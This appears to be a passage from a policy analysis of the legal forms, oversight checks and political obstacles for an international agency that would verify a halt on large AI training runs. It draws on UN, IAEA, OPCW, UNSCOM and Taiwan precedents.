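Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, which is one reason some people want a halt agency inside the United Nations. Others want to keep it out of an organization whose 193 member governments have conflicting interests. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. But the IAEA is only partly inside the UN, and negotiators could choose from several other legal forms.

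### The legal forms

The General Assembly can create bodies by resolution under Article 22 of the UN Charter, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. Important questions, including the budget, need two-thirds of the votes cast, and no state has a veto. However, the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, so its inspectors could not enter a country without its consent.

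The Security Council can create bodies under Article 29 and can oblige every UN member to cooperate with them. It did this in 1991 with UNSCOM in Iraq. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it.

A specialized agency is a separate organization with its own treaty, members and budget. It joins the UN system through an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly must approve that agreement. The UN can then make recommendations to the agency but cannot give it orders. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both have this status.

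The IAEA is an autonomous organization, although journalists often call it a UN agency. It signed its own agreement with the UN in 1957, reports to the General Assembly every year, and can take security matters directly to the Security Council. The OPCW has slightly looser ties to the UN. Its convention requires it to inform the UN only of particularly grave cases, and its cooperation agreement with the UN took effect in 2001, four years after the organization opened.

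Finally, governments can form a coalition with no formal link to the UN. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules without a treaty. The MIRI draft is closest to this form, although it uses a treaty. Under Article 102 of the Charter, UN members must register their treaties with the UN, and they cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body.

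| Legal form | Who creates it | Who pays | To whom it reports | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly body | The Assembly, by resolution | All UN members, and donors | General Assembly | More than a third of those voting, on important questions |
| Security Council body | The Council, by resolution | UN members, donors or the target state | Security Council | Any of the five permanent members |
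| Specialized agency | States, by treaty | Its members | Its own governing bodies, and the Economic and Social Council | Whoever its treaty allows |
| Autonomous organization (IAEA) | States, by treaty | Its members | Its own governing bodies, the Assembly and the Security Council | Whoever its treaty allows |
| Independent treaty body (OPCW) | States, by treaty | Its members | Its own governing bodies, and the UN in grave cases | Whoever its treaty allows |
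| Coalition | The participating governments | The participants | Nobody outside it | Any participant, if it decides by consensus |

### What the UN could add

Almost every country belongs to the UN. But according to the ICT4Peace paper *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. A halt would need these countries' help, because developers could move chips and researchers there. Their governments would probably find it easier to admit inspectors from an organization they had helped set up than from one run by the United States and China.

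The UN is also a natural place to negotiate what countries would get in return for accepting limits. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding limits unless the same deal gives them access to AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members peaceful nuclear technology. Many poorer countries think the nuclear powers have not kept that promise, so Stauffacher wants access to AI to be funded and provided early.

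But Stauffacher's binding rules would start at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, at least a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. Most countries would give up nothing under the higher threshold, because nobody in them trains models that large. The lower one would restrict universities and companies in many more countries, so those governments would probably ask for more in return.

A treaty can also have broad membership and still lack the countries that matter most. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty at the negotiating conference, and supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later India has not signed, and the treaty is still not in force. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a UN conference, but every nuclear-armed country stayed away. The Assembly could probably produce a popular treaty against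 superintelligence in the same way, but it would include neither the United States nor China.

The best argument for involving the UN is the Security Council's power to bind countries that never signed the treaty. In 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the Council required every country to criminalize the financing of terrorism. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It could likewise order every government to register its AI chips and forbid large training runs, without waiting for 193 parliaments to approve a treaty.

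An agency outside the UN can also benefit from this power. Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council's attention, so a coalition could have one of its members do this.

### The veto

The Security Council has never been able to sanction its own permanent members, because each can veto any sanctions against itself. A UN halt agency would therefore have no more power to punish the United States or China than the MIRI draft's two-member council would. Russia, Britain and France could also each block the creation of a Security Council inspectorate, even if the United States and China both wanted it.

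A veto can also end monitoring that has already begun. A panel of experts reported to the Council for years on violations of the sanctions against North Korea, but the Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, with 13 members in favor and China abstaining, and the panel closed. That October, the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up a monitoring team outside the UN. Russia could not veto the new team, but Russia and China can dismiss its findings as the work of North Korea's opponents.

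The Security Council could protect a halt agency by giving it a mandate with no end date. Closing the agency would then require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. A government that later changed its mind could still obstruct inspections on its own territory, but it could not abolish the agency.

Changing the veto itself is not realistic. In *Reviewing the UN Charter*, Ryan (2026) wants diplomats to begin preparing a conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council could call one, and no permanent member could veto that decision. But changes to the Charter take effect only if all five permanent members ratify them, so each can block any change to its veto.

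### What a separate body could avoid

Those who favor a separate organization expect it to be faster, and the UN's record on AI supports them. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, but it did not meet until 18 months later, even though it was only advisory. However, independent treaties can also be slow. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. The UN can also act quickly when the Security Council's permanent members agree, as they did on the 2001 resolution on terrorism.

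Secrecy is another reason to keep the organization separate from the UN, because companies and armies will show inspectors less if the findings might reach 193 governments. But a link to the UN does not require sharing those findings, since the IAEA has such a link and keeps its inspection data confidential. An independent organization can also still be spied on. In 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the headquarters of the OPCW, which is independent of the UN.

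A separate body could also give more power to the countries that make and own AI chips, but so could a UN specialized agency, because its treaty can set its own voting rules. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as China. The IMF, which is a specialized agency, weights votes mainly by economic size. The United States has about 16.5% of them and can block the IMF's biggest decisions alone, because those need 85%. If an AI agency weighted votes by chips, smaller countries would have the same complaints about it as about a two-power council.

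A more convincing reason for separation is that it would keep the agency out of the General Assembly's other disputes. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, two American laws from the 1990s automatically ended US contributions, which made up 22% of its budget. The United States kept funding the OPCW after Palestine joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018, because it is not a UN agency under those laws. An AI agency outside the UN would be less likely to lose its American funding over a dispute unrelated to AI.

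Separation from the United Nations gives only partial protection from political disputes. In 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency for several months. A halt treaty could reduce the risk of such disputes by having its conference of all parties meet rarely and leaving inspections to a smaller council.

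Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. He argues that governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. He recommends that the UN add AI work to its existing agencies and concentrate on voluntary, non-military measures. He mainly criticises the idea of an agency with a broad and vague mandate, and he grants that a narrower task might cause less disagreement. A halt agency's task would be narrow, but it would be the kind of security work on which he expects the Security Council's permanent members to disagree.

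### Taiwan

The choice of legal form matters a great deal for Taiwan, the home of TSMC's chip factories. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's only representative and expelled Taiwan's delegates, and Taiwan has had no seat since. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but the invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted. Inspections of chip factories should not depend on an invitation that China can block.

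The IAEA found a more durable arrangement. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it lost its seat, and it already had agreements that let inspectors in. In December 1971 the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States signed a further safeguards agreement, and inspections continued after the agency recognized Beijing. The agency deals with Taiwan's authorities on a non-governmental basis and calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports. Each year it publishes its conclusions about the nuclear material there, as it does for member states. Taiwan has also accepted the wider inspector access provided by the 1997 Additional Protocol.

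American pressure helped make the arrangement work. The United States supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel and was its main military protector. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

The OPCW has no equivalent arrangement. Taiwan has a large chemical industry and says it follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it cannot join, and OPCW inspectors do not visit its plants. The IAEA already had agreements with Taiwan when the island lost its seat, while the OPCW would have had to write a new one against Beijing's wishes. A chip agency would also start without an agreement, so its founders should settle the terms for Taiwan before the treaty takes effect, while China still wants something from the other parties.

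Organizations outside the UN have admitted Taiwan on terms that Beijing tolerates. The World Trade Organization lets "separate customs territories" join, and Taiwan joined as one in January 2002, three weeks after China. Some fisheries commissions have a category for "fishing entities", which lets Taiwan take part in decisions alongside China. A halt treaty could create a similar category for places that make chips.

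The choice of inspectors would also matter. The MIRI draft relies on American and Chinese inspectors to check each other's data centres, but Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese officials into TSMC's factories. International staff could count the chips instead. But the CTB would have to give both powers everything it learned, including any manufacturing secrets, so its information-sharing rule would need an exception for Taiwan. The CTB could report the number, type and destination of the chips without describing how TSMC makes them.

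### The UN's talks on AI in 2026

The UN's main forum for governments to discuss AI rules is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the scientific panel, and it first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Stauffacher nevertheless wants governments to negotiate a binding agreement on extreme risks through the Dialogue. The two views are compatible, because governments could work out an outline in the Dialogue and the Assembly could then vote to open formal treaty negotiations.

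AI was a major subject when world leaders met at the General Assembly in September. A group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration on 21 September that AI must remain under human control, as Aguirre recounts. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

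These statements show that some heads of government are concerned about losing control of AI, but they are much weaker evidence of support for a halt. Pacing could mean a modest slowdown, and common tests would let development continue. The 22 countries are only about a ninth of the UN's members, and their declaration does not bind them.

### China's new organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency, although Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful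 of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could soon legally exist.

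WAICO's aims have little to do with a halt. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as helping developing countries build AI skills, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, and none of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspection. The 37 members that SESEC lists include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all important to the chip supply chain, are not on the list.

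WAICO's voting rule is more open than the MIRI draft's. All members sit on its Council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 26 out of 38, so as few as 18 votes could carry a decision. China has no formal veto. If only three countries ratify, two votes could decide for everyone. Magliveras worries that one would be enough, but two-thirds of a two-member quorum is more than one vote.

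WAICO's funding rules would need to change before it could inspect anyone. It may accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. This is reasonable for funding training courses, but an inspectorate should not take donations from the companies it inspects.

China's decision to found WAICO shows that it will support an international AI organization with a formal treaty and that it wants developing countries to have votes, but not that it would accept inspections. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment warned that rivals such as the United States and China might found competing bodies, and that governments would choose among them based on which rules they liked. If the United States answered WAICO with its own organization, a halt would become harder to negotiate, because each side would prefer to build it around its own institution.

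### American policy

The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. His administration voted against even the UN's advisory panel on AI, so it seems very unlikely to accept UN inspectors in American data centres.

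However, the administration has not rejected all arms control organizations. The IAEA and the OPCW were not among the 66 bodies. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification. The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If Washington ever supported a halt, these choices suggest it would prefer direct talks with Beijing and a separate, specialized agency.

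### Who could legally verify a halt

A government can always invite foreign inspectors, so any of these organizations could run a voluntary trial if its rules allowed it. But compulsory inspections need a legal basis that binds the country being inspected.

| Body | Could it require inspections of data centres now? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | No | A treaty, since the General Assembly cannot impose inspections |
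| New General Assembly body | No, only where a government invites it | A treaty |
| New Security Council body | Yes, in every UN member state | Nothing, if nine members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it |
| IAEA | No, its Statute covers atomic energy | An amendment that two-thirds of its members accept, and new inspection agreements |
| OPCW | No, its convention covers chemical weapons | An amendment, which any member can block |
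| WAICO | No, its agreement covers civilian cooperation | A new agreement that includes inspections and military sites |
| US-Chinese incident channel | No | A new agreement between the two governments |
| Coalition Technical Body | No, it does not exist | A treaty such as the MIRI draft |

Even without a treaty, the General Assembly could create a register of large data centres. It created a similar one for arms, to which governments have reported their imports and exports of tanks, warplanes and other major weapons since 1992. Reporting is voluntary and nobody inspects the entries. A data centre register on the same terms would miss secret sites, but it would give a later inspectorate a list to start from.

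Only the Security Council could impose inspections without a new treaty, and the United States and China would both have to allow it. If they agreed to that, they could also agree on a treaty, which would give them more control over the details and leave Russia without a veto. The most practical form is therefore a separate organization like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with its own council and budget and a special arrangement for Taiwan. It could sign a cooperation agreement with the UN later. The Security Council could then extend the ban to countries that stayed out of the treaty.

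The Security Council and the OPCW have worked together in this way before. In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and the Security Council made it binding the same day. Inspectors were already in the country when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force for Syria more than two weeks later, and ships had removed the declared chemicals by June 2014. Syria had hidden part of its programme, but the operation eliminated about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It was possible because the United States and Russia had negotiated the terms first.

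## Checks on the monitoring authority

An organization with staff in every large data centre would need supervision. Under the MIRI draft, the CTB would have a lot of information about companies and researchers, and could stop a company's work with a single order. The table lists six ways such an authority could go wrong, with a check against each.

| Danger | Possible check | In the MIRI draft? |
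|---|---|---|
| It leaks commercial or military secrets | Confidentiality duties, access logs and an outside audit | Duties and logs, but no audit |
| It serves one state's intelligence service | Limits on who receives its data and how they may use it | No, two states receive everything |
| It widens its mandate | Review conferences, and a court that can rule on its powers | Conferences every three years, but no court |
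| It suppresses lawful research | Appeal by the researcher to an independent body | No, researchers can only ask the CTB to reconsider |
| It favours some firms | Published decisions and an inspector-general | Neither |
| It refuses to end the halt | Independent scientific findings and a regular vote | Neither |

The Executive Council can also recall the director-general, which might help against any of these dangers. The tribunal proposed in *A Narrow Path* could review the authority's decisions if the tribunal's rules let companies and researchers bring cases.

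### Why victims cannot easily sue

Member states usually grant international organizations immunity from national courts by treaty. Without immunity, a government that wanted to keep inspectors out of a data centre could ask its own judges to stop them.

But immunity can leave victims without compensation. In October 2010 a cholera epidemic began in Haiti after sewage from a UN peacekeeping camp reached a river, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that they could not sue, even though the UN's convention on immunity requires it to offer another way to settle such claims.

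The Chemical Weapons Convention states that the OPCW is not liable if its staff reveal confidential information. Its director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them, but the organization does not compensate the company whose secrets were revealed. The 1998 US act that implements the convention partly fills this gap by letting companies sue the US government for some kinds of damage that OPCW inspectors cause.

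The MIRI draft does not mention immunity, compensation or a court for private claims. Negotiators would probably add the usual immunity, so they should also require every party to compensate its own companies for leaks, as the United States does. This would not help a company whose own government had arranged the leak.

### Who guards the secrets

The draft's confidentiality rules, such as supervised and logged access to training data, are reasonable but limited. Revealing an informant's identity without authorization violates the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

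Logs deter theft only if someone independent reads them, and the draft doesn't assign anyone to do this. Most large treaty organizations have an internal oversight office and an external auditor, often the national audit office of a member state. The CTB's director-general could set up a similar oversight office, but Article III also lets the director-general disband divisions, even one that is investigating the director-general. The treaty itself should therefore create an inspector-general elected by all the parties and removable only by them.

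An inspector-general would also give the CTB's own staff somewhere to report misconduct. The draft protects people who report violations of the agreement or activities that risk human extinction, so an official who saw a colleague sell a company's code to a competitor might not be protected. Confidentiality rules can also silence staff who think their organization is wrong. In 2020, after two former inspectors' criticism of an OPCW report on an attack in Syria reached the press, an OPCW inquiry found that they had broken its confidentiality rules. An independent inspector-general would give staff in a similar dispute an alternative to leaking.

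### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

UNSCOM began eavesdropping in Iraq for its own purposes. Iraqi security units were moving documents and materials to hide them, and inspectors wanted to listen to the units' radios. According to Time, the inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, and his colleagues worried that the Iraqis would catch someone with the equipment. The inspectors were also collecting more recordings than they could handle.

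The United States took over the work in 1998. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that only international staff with American security clearances could then take part. According to a press report cited by the Arms Control Association, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy only the intercepts that concerned banned weapons. American officials replied that UN resolutions had asked governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. They also blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its leaders.

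A second operation is harder to defend. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment, without its knowledge, to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The information had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate.

Ritter's other accusations are less certain. He claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organized it, but CBS News noted that he did not provide proof for everything he said. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied. According to a newspaper story quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had seen convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the Americans spy.

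An outside power can capture an inspectorate by helping it, as happened with UNSCOM. The commission relied on a member state for a capability it lacked, and lost control over who saw the results. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and when this was disclosed, it had a much better argument for keeping them out.

The MIRI draft would make much of this arrangement official. The CTB must share everything with the United States and China, so an inspection in India or France would give information to two foreign governments. Under Article X, however, challenge inspectors must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to share everything.

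A better rule would give both powers all the data on each other's sites, but only compliance data on everyone else's. It would also forbid them to use any of it for purposes other than checking compliance. The CTB could log every file that each power opens and show the log to the country the file came from. These measures would not stop a determined intelligence service from hiding an antenna in a camera, but technicians from several countries could reduce that risk by opening and checking a random sample of the equipment.

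### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation, accusing him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. Bustani later said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have weakened the case for war.

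The American motion won 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions. It failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all council members. The United States then called a special session of the conference of all parties, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the members present voted to remove him.

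Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. He argued, among other things, that the conference had given in to an American threat to withhold funding. The OPCW replied that the dismissal was a political decision that no employment tribunal could review.

The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected the OPCW's argument and annulled Bustani's dismissal. The judges found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. They held that an organization violates the independence of its officials if it can dismiss its head whenever it likes. Grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the accused had a proper chance to answer before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary until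 May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages.

The judgment came nearly 15 months after the dismissal. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and a successor was already running the OPCW. So although the tribunal established an important principle, it did not stop a powerful member from replacing an official it disliked. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported that the same tribunal has since ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two former deputy directors-general whose contracts the WTO's head ended in 2021.

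Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could recall the CTB's director-general without giving a reason or holding a hearing. Because the council acts by consensus, neither power could recall the director-general alone, a rule that would have protected Bustani. But recall would be nearly useless against a director-general who secretly worked for one of the two powers, since that power would block it. It would work best against a director-general who had displeased both powers, perhaps by reporting that both had cheated.

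The treaty should list the grounds for removing the director-general and have an independent panel of judges decide whether the evidence supports them. The judges could suspend the director-general on full pay during the case, which they would have to decide within perhaps 60 days. The parties should also accept in writing the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction over the director-general. UNESCO has included such a clause in its director-general's contract since 1999, and a similar one would have spared Bustani part of his legal fight.

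### Kadi and the right to a hearing

Private people have even less protection than officials. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda, which required all UN members to freeze his assets. The committee gave him no hearing and showed him no evidence, and no UN court could review its decision.

Kadi challenged the European Union regulation that froze his money. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it could hardly question a measure the Security Council required. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling and found that his rights to be heard and to effective judicial review were "patently not respected". *Terrorism and the ECJ* (Tridimas, 2009) explains that the court treated Security Council resolutions as binding in international law but did not let them override the EU's own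 fundamental rights standards.

The European Court of Justice let the freeze on Kadi's money stand for up to three more months so that EU officials could correct the procedure. They sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again, and he sued again. In July 2013 the court ruled that no evidence supported those accusations that were specific enough for him to answer. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years.

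The first judgment also put pressure on the Security Council, which created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine removal requests from people on the list and strengthened the role in 2011. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. The committee can still overrule the ombudsperson, but a single government can no longer block a removal just by withholding consent.

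A halt authority could classify a researcher's work as banned, assign auditors to a laboratory or refuse to allow a company's training run. Under Article VIII of the MIRI draft, researchers and organizations can ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the limits on research. This is more than many treaties offer, but the division would be judging its own decisions. Only governments can start a dispute under Article XI, so a researcher would need their government to bring one for them.

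The Kadi judgments suggest that European courts would fill part of this gap by reviewing the national laws that carry out the treaty. Those courts could not order the CTB to do anything. Protection would differ by country, because a Chinese researcher is much less likely than a German one to win against a government security measure. Fair procedures would also make a halt treaty more effective, because national courts would be less likely to suspend its rules, and each suspension would make the banned work legal somewhere.

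The simplest remedy is a small appeals panel outside the CTB. Any person or company directly affected by a CTB decision could appeal and would receive at least a summary of the evidence. The panel could see the secret evidence and let a lawyer with a security clearance challenge it. Companies should also be able to appeal against unequal treatment. If the CTB published its approval and refusal rates by country, everyone could see whether inspectors refused training runs from rival countries more often than those from allies.

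### Countries without a council seat

The weakest checks in the MIRI draft are those available to the other parties. They can complain about a violation, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council can ignore their recommendations, and the conference has no stated power to change anything. Review conferences can achieve little even when every party has an equal say. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document.

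Checks on the authority matter most if it widens its mandate. Stauffacher warns that an AI treaty's threshold must be tightly limited to extreme risks, so that nobody can use it for broader regulation. MIRI's draft is less strict. The CTB's own work can change the definition of "dangerous AI activities", and the Research Controls division can change the definition of restricted research, subject to a veto by either power. The director-general can also change the limits for 30 days in an emergency.

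The draft already covers much more than AI chips. Article VI bars parties from selling other advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement without the CTB's authorization. "Advanced" means made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers introduced 28-nanometre chips around 2011 and still use the technology for cars and household electronics. The rule would prevent outsiders from building AI systems out of ordinary chips. It would also give two governments a say over much of the outside world's electronics trade, and they could use this as leverage in unrelated disputes.

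The parties without council seats should be able to call a special conference if a third of them agree. The conference could elect the inspector-general, demand reasons for any new restriction and cancel it by a two-thirds vote. These parties also need people who can understand an audit of a chip agency. Stauffacher recommends paying for developing countries' officials and researchers to take part in AI governance, and the same money could train their auditors.

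A regular vote would also help if officials or governments came to prefer a permanent halt. The halt should not lapse automatically, because a deadlock would then end it. But the treaty could require the council to explain at each review conference which conditions for ending the halt remained unmet, and the independent scientists could publish their own assessment.

### Would a halt authority enable authoritarian rule?

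Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, predicts that a ban on dangerous training would lead to "an all-seeing police state". Put more carefully, the argument has five premises:

1. AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so whoever controls them has power over much of the economy.
2. Inspectors cannot find forbidden uses without looking into lawful ones.
3. As methods improve, they will have to watch smaller and more ordinary computers.
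4. Someone will eventually use these powers against political opponents or competitors.
5. The resulting regime could last indefinitely and might be worse than the danger the halt was supposed to prevent.

The comparison with uranium supports the first premise, because governments can guard nuclear fuel without watching the people who use the electricity, while an authority that monitors chips has to know something about what customers are computing. Under the MIRI draft, people could still use existing models and small clusters.

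The second premise is only partly true. Experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that electrical measurements can distinguish training a model from ordinary use without reading anyone's messages. But if existing models became good enough to do forbidden research, inspectors would have to read prompts and answers, and the premise would be much stronger.

In Haldar's version of the third premise, governments would have to police every processor and forbid encryption. The MIRI draft does not require this now, though better algorithms could eventually force inspectors to track individual chips. Scher and colleagues want to avoid such tracking by restricting research, which means watching people instead of home computers.

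Monitoring researchers carries its own risks. The draft would allow the authority to interview researchers and track their employment. MIRI's earlier ISIA draft would also have tracked their whereabouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, but the draft also covers people in "adjacent" fields, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The researcher's home government may observe the interviews to prevent misconduct. Its presence would protect a researcher in a free country but could intimidate one in a dictatorship.

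Nobody can prove the fourth premise in advance, but the example of UNSCOM makes it hard to dismiss. The main threat would probably come from national governments, because the CTB would have inspectors but no police or army. A government that already wanted to track its scientists or control its data centres could claim that the treaty required it.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A regime that controlled AI chips would still need police, soldiers and officials to obey it, and people have overthrown governments that had extensive surveillance, including East Germany's. Lasting tyranny is possible, but the argument needs more evidence that a halt would make it likely.

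#### The reply that a race concentrates power more

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement's powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous. They say a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the system is aligned, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a halt would prevent this and give governments time to set up better institutions. They add that many of the powers are not new, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research.

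If superintelligence is possible and obeys its owners, control over it could give them far more power than a register of chips gives an inspector. It could also remove the usual limit on dictators, because they would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. These risks are a good reply to people who compare a halt with a free and peaceful status quo.

However, this reply applies only if someone aligns a superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. In MIRI's main scenario, the reason for a halt is extinction, so the question of who rules does not arise. The estimate of one to ten people is also a guess. Several companies might reach superintelligence at about the same time, or governments might take over their projects, although a takeover would only move the power to a different small group.

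Existing surveillance powers also offer little reassurance. In democracies, courts, legislatures and a free press oversee these powers, and all have sometimes failed to restrain them. None of these institutions would oversee the CTB. Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But their draft gives control to only two governments and lets the director-general decide whether to publish detailed findings.

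The reply therefore supports a halt over a race, but not one with so few checks, because an audit, an appeals panel and a fair procedure for removing officials would not restart the race.

### Restraint and speed

Checks can also make a halt less effective, because a review that protects a lawful company can also delay action against one that is cheating. If inspectors needed a judge's approval to pause a forbidden run at a large data centre, and the judge took two days, the run might already be over.

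A rough calculation shows why both too few and too many checks are a problem. Let x be the chance that a race ends in extinction, r the chance that it ends in lasting tyranny, and e the share of these risks that a halt removes. If the halt itself leads to lasting tyranny with probability a, its benefit is

e(x + r) − a

The table assumes that x is 10%, the figure Scher and colleagues use for extinction. All the other figures, including the 5% for r, are invented for illustration.

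| Type of halt | Share of risk removed (e) | Risk added (a) | Benefit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few checks | 50% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Fast checks | 45% | 2% | 4.75 |
| Slow checks | 20% | 1% | 2 |

In this example, fast checks are worth having even though they let a few more violations through. Slow checks reduce abuse further, but they weaken enforcement so much that the halt is less useful than one with few checks. Someone who considered lasting tyranny twice as bad as extinction would value checks more.

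The best compromise is to let the authority take reversible actions immediately but require a review before irreversible ones. Inspectors could pause a training run or seal a rack of chips at once, but the order would lapse unless the appeals panel confirmed it within a few days. Destroying chips, publishing a company's secrets or accusing a researcher by name should wait for the panel's review. The deadline is essential because the UN's supposedly temporary freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets lasted more than a decade.

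Some cases do not fit this rule. An attack on a suspected secret data centre cannot be undone, but a forbidden training run there might be days from completion. A panel that insisted on better evidence could prevent a war based on a false report, or it could give a real project time to finish.
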